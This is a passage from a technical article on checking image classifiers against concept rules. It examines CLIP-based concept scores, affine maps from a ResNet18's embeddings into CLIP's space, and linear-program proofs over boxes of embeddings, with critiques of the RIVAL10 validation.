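$$\lVert x - (t+v) \rVert^2 = \lVert x - t \rVert^2 - 2\,v \cdot x + 2\,v \cdot t + \lVert v \rVert^2 .$$

Since $v \cdot t$ is the same for every text, all the distances change by the same amount and the nearest text stays the nearest. Chowers and colleagues prove this and use it to narrow the gap. In their experiments, moving the texts towards the images this way left zero-shot accuracy unchanged and made the answers less sensitive to noise in the text embeddings. It also improved accuracy when they reworded the answers in a question-answering test, even though rewording does not meet the assumptions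 of their proof. The move can still change which texts pass a fixed threshold, because it changes the distances themselves.

Other tools built on CLIP also use relative scores. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) describes a method that extracts the most representative concepts for each image and uses them to choose a varied set of images for people to label. A few wrong concepts have a limited effect on that selection, but one wrong ordering of scores can make a specification fail.

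### Phrases that score high on everything

An ordering cancels whatever raises or lowers all phrases together, but not an advantage that belongs to one phrase. Let $\mu$ be the average embedding of a broad set of images, with every image embedding scaled to length 1 first, and let $t$ be the text direction for a concept, also of length 1. The score of the concept on image $x$ splits into two parts:

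$$\cos(x,t) = \mu \cdot t + (x - \mu) \cdot t.$$

The first part is the phrase's average score, which is the same for every picture, and the second part depends on what this picture shows. Suppose "patterned" averages 0.25 over all kinds of photographs and "wings" averages 0.21. On a photograph of a plain white plane, "patterned" might score 0.25 and "wings" 0.24. The expected predicate $wings > patterned$ is then false, even though "wings" is well above its average and "patterned" is not.

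Such offsets exist in real models. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) found that a word's average score on ImageNet pictures was correlated with how often the word occurs in LAION-400M, a large public collection of images and captions. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), Sato, Kiyama and colleagues show that a careless correction can make matters worse. They shifted images and texts towards each other along the line between their averages, without first making the shift perpendicular to the differences between texts. This gave each class name a bonus that depended on its position along that line. When the shift closed the gap between the two averages, a few classes received a large share of the predictions and accuracy fell. Across ten datasets, the rank correlation between a class's bonus and the number of images assigned to it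 averaged 0.74.

The 2023 technique corrects each phrase's score by subtracting its average over a wide range of random images. In the plane example, that leaves 0.03 for "wings" and 0 for "patterned", so the predicate becomes true. After this correction, $A > B$ means that $A$'s score exceeds its average by more than $B$'s does. The averages depend on the reference images, so if these were all planes, "wings" would lose most of its lead.

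Centring the texts similarly makes an attribute's score depend on the other attributes in the list. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier score that subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding, and the average attribute-text embedding from each text embedding, before taking the cosine. With only two attributes, the centred texts are exact opposites, so one attribute's score is always minus the other's, and an image could never score high on both "wheels" and "metallic". With longer lists, the paper found that removing a single attribute could change the scores drastically. Mangal and colleagues do not centre the embeddings, so their predicates do not depend on a reference set, but they keep whatever offsets CLIP has.

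The two encoders can also group the same classes differently. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, arranged classes into trees by the similarity of their embeddings, for 13 models and four datasets. The trees from text embeddings were closer to human taxonomies, while the image embeddings were better at telling classes apart. In one model, the image embeddings grouped birds with deer. A concept direction that fits the text embeddings well may therefore fit the image embeddings less well.

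### The validation on RIVAL10

To test whether these scores agree with human understanding, Mangal and colleagues computed a satisfaction probability for each of the 522 expected predicates on the test images of its class. They report consistently high probabilities for trucks, except for predicates involving "text", and similar results for cars and the other classes. They take this as strong evidence that CLIP supplies a high-quality map. They saw similar trends when they computed the scores from the ResNet18's embeddings instead.

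Although the results are described as "consistently high", a fair number of predicates may have fallen short of 95%. For their later proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only the predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images, and their results for CLIP cover 37 truck rules and 32 car rules. If those are all the rules that passed the filter, 35 of the 72 truck predicates and 13 of the 45 car predicates failed it. "Text" can account for at most 12 of the 35 truck failures, because it is the relevant concept in only 12 truck predicates.

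Part of the trouble with "text" may be that the test treats it as present on every truck. If 71% of trucks have visible writing, just enough for "text" to count as relevant, and the order is random on the rest, $text > horns$ would hold on only about 85% of trucks even with a perfect scorer. CLIP may also embed captions such as "a photo of the text." closer to signs and printed pages than to a vehicle with a company name on its side. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

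The larger weakness is that a map can pass this test without detecting any concept in an image. A map could use CLIP only to guess the image's class, then score each concept by the share of that class's training images labeled with that concept. Every image classified as a truck would get the same high score for "wheels" and the same low score for "ears", whether or not its wheels were visible. Under the 70% rule, every relevant concept would score above 0.7 and every irrelevant one 0.7 or less, so all the expected predicates would hold whenever the class guess was right. CLIP rarely gets the class wrong on RIVAL10, so this map would satisfy almost all the predicates, probably more than CLIP's real concept scores do.

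Mangal and colleagues point out that, once someone has supplied the predicates, their validation requires no images with concept labels. This saves labeling work, but it also means the validation can't tell whether a high score for wheels reflects wheels visible in the picture or the fact that the picture is of a truck, and trucks have wheels. The test can expose a bad map, since a scorer that often scored ears higher than wheels on trucks would fail. Passing it shows that the scores fit the class on average.

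### Scores against labels on individual images

Testing whether CLIP detects a concept in a particular picture requires comparing pictures that show the concept with pictures that don't, preferably within one class. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* made that comparison and concluded that CLIP's scores do not reliably indicate whether a concept is present.

Lu and colleagues provide a second measurement, using a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, the type Mangal and colleagues used. They tested it on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces with labels for attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling. Raw CLIP scores gave the right answer for 79.4% of the attribute labels. But if most attributes are missing from most faces, a program that always answers "absent" is also right most of the time. Such a program would have an F1 score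 of 0, while CLIP's F1 score averaged 0.44 out of 1 across the attributes.

Lu and colleagues ran a second experiment that needs no threshold. For 20 attributes, they compared the scores of pictures with and without the attribute and reported Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, $d$ can be converted into the chance that a random picture with the attribute outscores a random picture without it. That chance is 50% if the score carries no information about the attribute.

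| Kind of attribute | Cohen's $d$, raw CLIP | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Global, such as gender (11) | 0.83 | about 72% |
| Local, such as eyeglasses (5) | 1.47 | about 85% |
| Other, such as smiling (4) | 0.80 | about 71% |

CLIP's scores therefore contain information about individual pictures, but they order many pairs wrongly. The figures for faces alone may be lower, because the image set also included furniture. If the furniture counted as "without eyeglasses", some of the separation is the difference between faces and furniture. Lu and colleagues' own score also looks at small patches of the image and adds, for each attribute, a caption such as "This is a photo without eyeglasses." It raised $d$ for the local attributes to 2.03, but improved accuracy in the labelling test only from 79.4% to 79.8%.

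CLIP seems to handle some kinds of concept better than others. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) draws heat maps of the image regions that contribute to a match with a text, and compares them with the true outlines of objects in CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The heat maps marked the right objects for colour words, but the paper found that CLIP had only limited knowledge of shape and material. This is a problem for the RIVAL10 vocabulary, which includes "metallic", "rectangular", "tall" and "long" but no plain colours. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) summarises earlier findings that CLIP does worse with abstract words, concepts that are rare in web data and words that evoke no mental image.

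The raw cosine may also leave some of CLIP's visual information unused. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) trained an additional projection from CLIP's embeddings to a list of concepts and applied it to separate patches of an image. In a picture of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the concept "a blue-gray body" scored high on the bird, while "a red face" stayed near zero. This is only one example, but it suggests that the image encoder can register where a feature is, which a single cosine for the whole picture does not show.

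RIVAL10's labels record which individual trucks have visible writing, so they could be used to test directly whether the score for "text" matches what people see. Mangal and colleagues used the labels only to decide which concepts belong to which class. Someone could compute how often $text > horns$ holds for trucks with writing and for trucks without. If the two shares were nearly equal, the score would reflect what trucks are generally like rather than whether a particular truck has writing on it. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) uses similar labels for birds, with wing colour, bill shape and breast pattern recorded by people for each of 5,794 test photographs, so the same comparison could be made there.

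## How can CLIP's concepts be read from a different classifier?

CLIP's score for "wheels" on a photograph depends only on the photograph and CLIP. Suppose two classifiers both label a picture "truck", one because of the wheels and the other because of the road underneath. If CLIP supplies the concept scores, the rule $predict(truck) \Rightarrow wheels > ears$ is either true for both or false for both. Any two classifiers that give the same answers pass and fail the same rules. Such a check compares a classifier's answers with CLIP's scores, but it gives no information about how the classifier represents the picture.

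Mangal and colleagues get that information by taking the concept scores from the classifier's own embedding. An ordinary classifier has no text encoder, so nothing connects the word "wheels" to the 512 unnamed numbers in its embedding. They connect the two with an alignment map, a function that takes the classifier's embedding of a picture and predicts the embedding CLIP would give the same picture. The prediction is in CLIP's space, so they can compare it with text in the usual way.

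### Fitting the map

The alignment map has the form

$$r(z) = Mz + d,$$

where $z$ is the classifier's embedding, $M$ is a matrix of constants and $d$ is a vector of constants. Mathematicians call such a function affine. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$, plus a constant. To choose the constants, a program runs both image encoders on the same set of images $D$ and minimises the average squared distance between prediction and target:

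$$\min_{M,\,d}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big\lVert M f_{enc}(x) + d - g^{img}(x) \big\rVert^2 .$$

This is ordinary least-squares regression with many outputs. It needs no captions or class labels, and it leaves both networks unchanged. The concept score then becomes

$$rep(con)(x) = \cos\big(M f_{enc}(x) + d,\; \overline{con}\big).$$

Moayeri and colleagues, who introduced the method, chose affine maps because a more flexible function might change the content of the embedding. A deep network in place of $M$ could learn to recognise wheels from faint traces in $z$, and the score would then describe that network instead of the classifier. An affine map can only reweight and add up what is already in $z$.

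With an affine map, every strength predicate is also a simple test on the classifier's embedding. Let $u$ be the difference between the two concept vectors, each scaled to length 1. The length of the mapped embedding divides both cosines, so it cancels, and $con_1 > con_2$ is true exactly when

$$u \cdot (Mz + d) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad (M^{\top}u)\cdot z + u \cdot d > 0 .$$

$M^{\top}u$ is a direction in the classifier's space, like the detectors that Kim and colleagues trained on example pictures, but it comes from two phrases.

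It is not obvious that an affine map should work between networks that were trained differently. *CAST* (2026) gives an argument for a closely related map, from CLIP's text embeddings to a classifier's weights. It argues that contrastive training, if it came close to its optimum, would leave only a linear relationship between texts and the averages of image classes. It also assumes that each visual property corresponds to a fixed direction in embedding space (the linear representation hypothesis). If both networks have such directions, one matrix can map CLIP's directions to the classifier's, even for classes not used to fit it. This explains why a linear map might generalise, but how well it does so has to be measured.

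### How Moayeri and colleagues tested it

Moayeri and colleagues fitted maps between pairs of models drawn from 19 networks trained on ImageNet and eight versions of CLIP. The 19 included ordinary ResNets, ResNets trained to resist small pixel changes, vision transformers, and self-supervised networks, which had learned from images without labels. For many pairs, the map predicted more than 60% of the variation in the target model's embeddings.

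They also passed the mapped embeddings to the target network's own head and compared the resulting accuracy with the target's normal accuracy. Maps into CLIP's space kept most of that accuracy. With some vision transformers as the source, accuracy rose above the target's own. An exact copy of the target's embeddings could not do better than the originals, so retained accuracy doesn't measure how exactly the map copies an embedding.

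The next test was zero-shot classification with CLIP's text encoder and mapped embeddings from the other networks. Self-supervised vision transformers, which were trained without class labels, reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 broad classes. These networks have about 25 million parameters, compared with about 80 million for the CLIP model, and their training set was roughly 0.3% the size of CLIP's.

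Results on simpler visual properties varied. Most mapped networks did barely better than chance at recognising digits, probably because telling digits apart helps little on ImageNet. Most did better than CLIP at naming colours, but that test set contained only eleven images, each a patch of one colour.

As a less formal check, Moayeri and colleagues used retrieval, ranking ImageNet pictures by how similar each picture's mapped embedding was to a phrase. For "red food", the top class was American lobster, and uncooked lobsters ranked last within that class. To find orange cats that were not indoors, they required a "cat" score at least three standard deviations above its average, an "orange" score at least two above, and an "indoors" score below average. Some phrases score high on everything, and measuring each phrase against its own average corrects for this, while strength predicates do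 not.

They also applied the map to a classifier head's weights for each ImageNet class, and had a language model turn each result into a single word. People judged the word relevant to pictures of the class in 92% to 95% of cases, depending on the network. So the map into CLIP's space preserves much of what defines a class.

The experiment closest to Con_spec used RIVAL10. Moayeri and colleagues mapped a ResNet50's embeddings into CLIP's space and scored each image against 28 attributes, including colours, compared with 18 attributes in the later case study. They then trained a linear layer to predict the class from those 28 scores alone, which is called a concept bottleneck. Its accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier that used the human attribute labels.

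This is weaker evidence for the concept scores than it looks, because any 28 reasonably varied measurements of a ResNet50's embedding would probably be enough to separate ten classes, even if the one called "wheels" were unrelated to wheels.

Moayeri and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with the labels directly, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a random image with an attribute scores higher on it than a random image without it. The AUROC averaged 0.8, where 0.5 is chance level, and was at least 0.75 for 72% of the attributes. It was highest for parts such as wheels, with values close to 1, and lowest for colours.

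This pattern fits the earlier worry that the scores may reflect only a picture's class. Colours vary within a class, so knowing that a picture shows a truck is little help in predicting whether the truck is red. The mapped embeddings were poor at predicting the same attributes that class membership predicts poorly. CLIP's own handling of colour may also be part of the reason.

### The map for the ResNet18

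In the RIVAL10 case study, both the ResNet18 and CLIP have embeddings of 512 numbers, so $M$ has 262,144 entries. Mangal and colleagues fitted the map to RIVAL10's training images. On the test images it had a mean squared error of 0.963 and a coefficient of determination, $R^2$, of 0.786. The second figure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}},$$

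so it is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for a map that gives every picture the average CLIP embedding. This map accounts for 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings and misses 21.4%.

Whether the error of 0.963 is low, as Mangal and colleagues say, depends on the scale of the embeddings. In the original method, Moayeri and colleagues rescale embeddings to a variance of 4.5 before fitting. If the later work kept that step, the error is 0.963/4.5 = 21.4% of the variance, which is exactly the share that an $R^2$ of 0.786 leaves unexplained. The error and the $R^2$ would then probably be the same measurement in different units, and shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.

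The satisfaction probabilities provide a separate check. They showed similar trends for the mapped embeddings and for CLIP alone, which Mangal and colleagues take as evidence that the map aligns the two spaces well. That seems right for whole classes, since pictures of trucks still score higher on "wheels" than on "ears" after passing through the ResNet18 and the map. But a satisfaction probability is an average over a class, and two sets of scores can have the same averages while disagreeing about which trucks satisfy a predicate.

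### A plane that becomes a ship

Mangal and colleagues call an alignment faithful if some map $r$ satisfies

$$r(f_{enc}(x)) = g^{img}(x) \quad\text{for every image } x.$$

With such a map, the mapped concept scores would equal CLIP's own scores on every picture. They give two test images on which their map falls short. The first shows a plane, which CLIP classifies correctly but the ResNet18 calls a ship. The mapped ResNet18 embedding is also closest to CLIP's caption for "ship". The second shows a ship, which CLIP recognises, but both the ResNet18 and the mapped embedding give "frog". In both cases the mapped embedding is far enough from CLIP's own embedding to change the class.

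The two pictures rule out only the map that Mangal and colleagues fitted. Ruling out every possible map would require two pictures with the same ResNet18 embedding but different CLIP embeddings. Such pairs, or at least pairs that come very close, almost certainly exist, because the ResNet18 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 numbers.

A perfectly faithful map would also be no use for checking the ResNet18, because the mapped scores would be CLIP's own, and the two truck classifiers from the start of this section would again pass and fail the same rules. We learn about the ResNet18 in particular only where the map's output differs from CLIP's embedding. For example, the mapped embedding of the plane reproduced the ResNet18's mistake, which suggests that the encoder, rather than the head, made the plane look like a ship. Hu and colleagues use this comparison to locate faults, on the assumption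 that the map is "of high quality". But a poorly fitted map would also produce differences, and a single mapped embedding does not show whether the classifier or the map is at fault.

### What the missing 21% may hide

The missing 21.4% of the variance may affect some concepts much more than others. If it were spread evenly over all concepts, every score would be slightly blurred but still useful. Suppose instead that the 512 numbers in CLIP's embedding varied independently and by the same amount. The map could then predict about 402 of them perfectly and the other 110 not at all. $R^2$ would still be about 0.786, but any concept that depended on those 110 would be lost.

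The invented embeddings from earlier show how this affects a rule. CLIP embedded the truck photograph as (2, 2, 1), "wheels" as (0, 4, 3) and "ears" as (4, −3, 0). Here are two possible predictions for that photograph, both the same distance from the target.

| Embedding of the photograph | Squared error | "wheels" | "ears" | $wheels > ears$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own: (2, 2, 1) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.13 | true |
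| First prediction: (2, 1, 2) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | true |
| Second prediction: (3, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.42 | 0.54 | false |

The squared error is 2 both times, but the second error happens to point away from "wheels" and towards "ears", which reverses the predicate.

Even an evenly spread error can change which of two close concepts ranks first. If the lead of "wheels" over "ears" has standard deviation $s$ across the images, an $R^2$ of 0.786 means the typical error in predicting that lead is $\sqrt{0.214}\,s \approx 0.46s$. If the errors follow a bell curve, CLIP's own scores would put "ears" first in about one in six of the images where the mapped lead of "wheels" is $0.46s$.

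Differences between classes probably account for much of the remaining 78.6%. If a classifier's embedding recorded only a picture's class, least squares would map every truck to the average CLIP embedding of trucks, and $R^2$ would equal the share of CLIP's variation that lies between classes. If that share were 70%, for example, a map could reach 0.786 by predicting all the differences between classes and only 29% of the variation within them. The ResNet18's embedding surely holds more than the ten classes, since its developers first trained it to distinguish a thousand. But a single $R^2$ over all ten classes doesn't measure how much detail about individual trucks the map recovers.

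This would be easy to measure. Least squares fits every direction at once, so the same $M$ and $d$ also give the best linear prediction of any single predicate's $u \cdot g^{img}(x)$. Someone could compute an $R^2$ for $wheels > ears$ alone, on only pictures of trucks. A value near zero would mean that the mapped lead carries almost no information about which trucks CLIP scores higher for wheels.

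A high value would not show that the classifier represents the concept itself, because the map uses whatever features predict CLIP's embedding. If trucks with visible wheels tend to stand on roads, $M$ can put weight on the classifier's features for roads, and the mapped score for "wheels" will rise with them. Two later methods use the same affine map to describe a classifier's features in words. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it to the features that matter most for a decision. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) scores descriptions by their influence on the prediction, since a concept can be readable from an embedding without affecting the prediction.

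### Which images, and how many dimensions?

A map is constrained only in the regions covered by the data used to fit it. Moayeri and colleagues varied the data they used to fit maps from three networks to a self-supervised ResNet. About a fifth of ImageNet's training images, some 250,000, gave nearly the same accuracy as the full set, and so did images from about a third of its thousand classes.

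The ResNet18 map was fitted to 21,000 images from ten classes. The narrow range of subjects is a bigger concern than the number of images, since each output has only 513 constants to fit. The test images come from the same ten classes, so the $R^2$ of 0.786 doesn't show how well the map works on images of other subjects, such as a bicycle or an empty road.

The training objective matters for a similar reason, since a map fitted for classes can discard information that concept rules need. Moayeri and colleagues tried training the map to get as many ImageNet classes right as possible, instead of using least squares. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points on tasks related to ImageNet, but fell by about 11 on unrelated ones, such as textures, colours and shapes.

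The lengths of the two embeddings set another limit. If a classifier's embedding had 300 numbers, its mapped embeddings could vary in at most 300 independent directions of CLIP's 512-dimensional space. Moayeri and colleagues report that maps from shorter embeddings to longer ones do worse, which they use to explain why maps out of CLIP kept less accuracy than maps into it. This affects methods that need maps in both directions, such as the one in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), which fits one map from a classifier to CLIP and another back. That method also subtracts averages from the image and concept embeddings before comparing them. This can change which of two concepts scores higher, so its scores aren't interchangeable with those of the original Con_spec study.

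More recent figures suggest that length is only part of the explanation. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues fitted maps from three classifiers to CLIP and to SigLIP, a similar model with a different training penalty. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

| Classifier | Images | Length of its embedding | $R^2$ to CLIP (512) | $R^2$ to SigLIP (768) |
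|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 512 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| DenseNet121 | CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The longest embedding has the worst fit, perhaps because ImageNet's pictures vary in more ways than CIFAR's small ones. The DenseNet121 fits SigLIP less well than CLIP, although its embedding is longer than both of theirs. The ResNet18 figure for RIVAL10, 0.786, is within the range of these results, so it seems typical of the method.

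Abbasishahkoo and colleagues consider these fits accurate enough for their image selection method. They compared its estimates of a set's variety with those of an established measure. With CLIP, the rank correlation was at least 0.90 for every classifier and set size. With SigLIP, it fell as low as 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which they attribute mainly to the less accurate map. If they are right, a drop in $R^2$ from 0.84 to 0.80 was enough to noticeably lower the correlation, even in a task that pools the concepts of hundreds of images. But SigLIP also differs from CLIP in other ways. Repeating the calculation with SigLIP's own image embeddings would show how much of the lower correlation comes from the map.

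## What can be proved about a classifier's concepts, and for which images?

When concept scores come from the classifier's own embedding, a computer can check a rule on any photograph with simple arithmetic. A proof has to cover a whole region of images, including pictures nobody has taken yet. Mangal and colleagues can attempt such proofs in seconds by working with embeddings instead of pixels, but the hard part is then knowing which photographs a proof covers.

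### Leaving the encoders out of the proof

To prove $predict(truck) \Rightarrow wheels > ears$ using CLIP's own scores, a verifier would have to follow every possible picture through two large networks, the ResNet18 that predicts the class and the CLIP image encoder used for the scores. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) calls scalability an essential criterion for verification methods because networks can have millions of parameters. Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that VNN-LIB, a format for passing problems to verifiers, describes one network at a time, so it cannot express a property of two networks together.

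The alignment map removes CLIP's image encoder from the problem. With $M$ and $d$ fixed, the concept score depends on the picture only through the classifier's embedding $w = f_{enc}(x)$:

$$\widehat{rep}(con)(w) = \cos(Mw + d,\; \overline{con}).$$

The predicted class also depends on the picture only through $w$, because $f(x) = f_{head}(w)$. Theorem 1 of Mangal and colleagues turns these two facts into a general result. For any Con_spec rule $e$ and any input scope $B$,

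$$(f, rep, B) \models e \;\Longleftrightarrow\; (f_{head}, \widehat{rep}, f_{enc}(B)) \models e,$$

where $f_{enc}(B)$ is the set of embeddings of the images in $B$. In words, the classifier satisfies a rule on a set of images exactly when its head satisfies the rule on the embeddings of those images.

The proof starts with the shortest rules and builds up to longer ones. The statement $predict(c)$ has the same truth value whether it is evaluated from an image $x$ or from its embedding $f_{enc}(x)$, and so does $con_1 > con_2$. The truth value of a rule built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so the agreement extends to every longer rule. Since $f_{enc}(B)$ contains exactly the embeddings of the images in $B$, a rule is true for every image in $B$ exactly when it is true for every embedding in $f_{enc}(B)$.

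This argument would fail for the strength predicates if they used CLIP's own scores, because two images with the same ResNet18 embedding could have different CLIP embeddings.

The ResNet18's head has 5,130 constants (ten classes with 512 weights each, plus ten offsets), and the map has 262,656. None of the encoder's constants appear in the proof, so an encoder ten times as large would make the proof no harder, as long as its embedding had the same length. The theorem holds wherever an engineer cuts the network in two, but it only helps in practice if the part after the cut is small.

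The theorem does not make $f_{enc}(B)$ easier to describe. If $B$ is "all photographs of trucks", nobody can write down the set of their embeddings. Even if $B$ is one photograph with small pixel changes, finding $f_{enc}(B)$ requires analysing the encoder, which the theorem was meant to avoid. Mangal and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a region of the embedding space directly. The input scope is then every image whose embedding falls in that region, whatever the image shows.

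### The check as a linear program

The region is a box, which sets a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$ for each of the 512 numbers in the embedding. To check the rule $predict(c) \Rightarrow con_1 > con_2$ over the box, a solver looks for a counterexample, an embedding $w$ that meets four conditions:

1. It lies in the box: $l_i \leq w_i \leq u_i$ for every $i$.
2. The head assigns it to class $c$. The head computes class scores $Aw + b$, so for each of the nine other classes $k$, $\sum_i (A_{c,i} - A_{k,i})\,w_i + (b_c - b_k) \geq 0$.
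3. The map sends it to $z = Mw + d$ in CLIP's space.
4. The second concept outscores the first: $\cos(z, \overline{con_2}) > \cos(z, \overline{con_1})$.

The first three conditions contain only weighted sums. The fourth compares cosines, but the length of $z$ cancels from both sides, as before, leaving $z \cdot q_2 > z \cdot q_1$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two concept vectors scaled to length 1. This is also a comparison of weighted sums.

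Mangal and colleagues also measure how badly a rule can fail. They add a number $\varepsilon$ to the fourth condition,

$$z \cdot q_2 > \varepsilon + z \cdot q_1,$$

and have the solver make $\varepsilon$ as large as the other conditions allow. Maximising a weighted sum under conditions that are themselves weighted sums is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers have solved routinely for decades. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is below zero, no counterexample exists and the rule holds throughout the box. If it is above zero, the solver returns an embedding that breaks the rule. At exactly zero the two concepts tie somewhere, and a strength predicate is false on a tie, so a result of zero shouldn't count as a proof.

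Rules that make concepts sufficient for a class can be harder to check. The negation of $hasCon(ears) \Rightarrow \neg predict(truck)$ is still a list of inequalities, since the embedding must score higher for ears than for each rival concept and higher for truck than for each rival class. But consider the rule that if metallic and wheels both score above ears, the prediction is truck or car. A counterexample could fall in any of RIVAL10's eight other classes, so apart from ties the check takes eight linear programs, one per class. Mangal and colleagues encode such alternatives as integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, but they don't report results for them.

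All of this relies on the head being a single linear layer. A head with several layers and non-linear steps between them would need a more powerful and usually slower solver.

### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose the embedding has two numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the classifier outputs "truck" whenever $w_1 \geq w_2$. Let the map leave the embedding unchanged, so $z = w$, and let the concept vectors be $(1, 0)$ for "wheels" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "ears", which both have length 1. The rule is $predict(truck) \Rightarrow wheels > ears$, and the amount by which an embedding violates it is

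$$\varepsilon = (0.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2) - w_1 = 0.8\,w_2 - 0.4\,w_1 .$$

This grows as $w_2$ rises and $w_1$ falls, so the solver raises $w_2$ and lowers $w_1$ until it reaches the edge of the box or the boundary where the class stops being "truck".

| Box | Worst embedding with class "truck" | Largest $\varepsilon$ | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ both from 0 to 2 | (2, 2) | 0.8 | no |
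| $w_1$ from 1.5 to 2, $w_2$ from 0 to 0.7 | (1.5, 0.7) | −0.04 | yes |
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ both from 0 to 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.08 | no |

In the first box, the rule fails at (2, 2), where "ears" scores 2.8 and "wheels" scores 2 before division by the length. In the second box, "wheels" leads by 0.04 even at the worst corner, which proves that the rule holds for every embedding in the box.

The third box is the first one shrunk to a tenth of its size. Its largest violation is also a tenth as large, but the cosines at (0.2, 0.2) are exactly the same as at (2, 2), about 0.71 for "wheels" and 0.99 for "ears". The measure $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the two cosines multiplied by the length of $z$:

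$$\varepsilon = \lVert z \rVert \,\big(\cos(z, \overline{con_2}) - \cos(z, \overline{con_1})\big).$$

A violation of 0.8 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the length of the vector. If Mangal and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to a variance of 4.5, as Moayeri and colleagues did, a typical mapped embedding would have a length of roughly $\sqrt{512 \times 4.5} = 48$. At that length, a violation of 4.8 would mean that the cosines differ by only 0.1.

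### Three ways to choose a box

Mangal and colleagues wanted boxes that contain the embeddings of real photographs and little else. They call this an unsolved problem because nobody knows how to describe realistic images exactly in mathematical terms. They tried three approximations. Each starts from a group of RIVAL10 photographs and sets the box's bounds to the smallest and largest values of each number in their embeddings.

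- **A1** uses all photographs that the ResNet18 assigns to the class.
- **A2** uses only those that it assigns to the class correctly.
- **A3** splits the photographs of a class into smaller groups and draws a separate box around each.

For A3, they reasoned that a classifier may recognise some trucks by one set of features and others by another. They grouped the photographs using an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, have since developed into a tool. The tool trains a decision tree on the numbers in one layer of a network. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "number 12 is positive and number 31 is not", and the photographs that meet them all form a group. The method produced 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

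Mangal and colleagues tried to prove only the strength predicates that had passed their 95% filter on the training images, because they considered these more likely to be meaningful and to hold. In an earlier version of the paper, they write more plainly that formal proofs are more likely for such predicates.

A 95% threshold still admits many rules that cannot be proved. RIVAL10 has roughly 2,100 training photographs of trucks, so a predicate that holds on 96% of them fails on about 84. If the ResNet18 classifies any of those 84 as a truck, and the predicate fails in the mapped scores, that photograph's embedding lies in the A1 box and is already a counterexample. Only rules with no exceptions among the photographs in the box could have been proved, and counting exceptions would have identified the others without a solver.

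### What the solver found for trucks and cars

The solver was SCIP, a standard optimisation program, and each check took less than a few seconds on an ordinary server processor. Proofs that include a network's other layers are much slower. Gopinath and colleagues studied a small handwritten-digit network with two convolutional layers and two further layers. One of its rules took 15 seconds to prove. For another, about the digit 2, their solver ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and ran out of time on the rest, taking 20 minutes in total.

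For the ResNet18, the large boxes gave violations, and A2 gave smaller ones than A1 for every rule on trucks and cars. The A3 boxes gave even smaller violations, and each seemed to satisfy a different set of rules. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the A3 boxes more precisely capture the inputs on which the classifier behaves correctly, and that each box has its own profile of concepts.

The correctly classified trucks are a subset of the photographs that the ResNet18 classifies as trucks, so the A2 box lies inside the A1 box. Its largest violation therefore cannot exceed the largest in the A1 box. The same holds for an A3 box when its photographs all come from the group that defined the larger box. To show that correctness or shared features matter, someone would have to compare these boxes with boxes around random groups of the same size. If the random boxes gave similar violations, the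 improvement would come from group size alone.

Mangal and colleagues also compare individual rules. Among the truck rules, $rectangular > patterned$ had the smallest violation, so they suggest it is likely to hold when the ResNet18 predicts "truck". They consider $wheels > \text{colored-eyes}$ less likely to hold because its violation was high. But both rules had passed the 95% filter, so both hold on nearly all training photographs of trucks. $\varepsilon$ is the violation at the worst point in a box, regardless of how many photographs come near that point, so the satisfaction probability is a better guide to how often a rule holds.

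Two of the 11 truck boxes and one of the 10 car boxes had a violation of zero for every rule. Each of these boxes contains only one photograph's embedding, so its upper and lower bounds are equal and there is nothing to maximise. The true value of $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two concepts' scores for that photograph, which is very unlikely to be exactly zero for every pair of concepts. The program probably did not let $\varepsilon$ go below zero, in which case a reported zero means that the rule holds. Either way, the result is equivalent to testing one photograph.

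The *Prophecy* tool also falls back to smaller regions when a proof fails. If it cannot prove a rule for a whole group of inputs, it fixes the layer's values at those of one example, and if that fails, it fixes the pixels too. Gopinath and colleagues note that the last step is bound to succeed, which guarantees that the program stops. Readers who see that a tool has "proved" a rule should therefore check how large a region the proof covers.

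### Embeddings that no photograph produces

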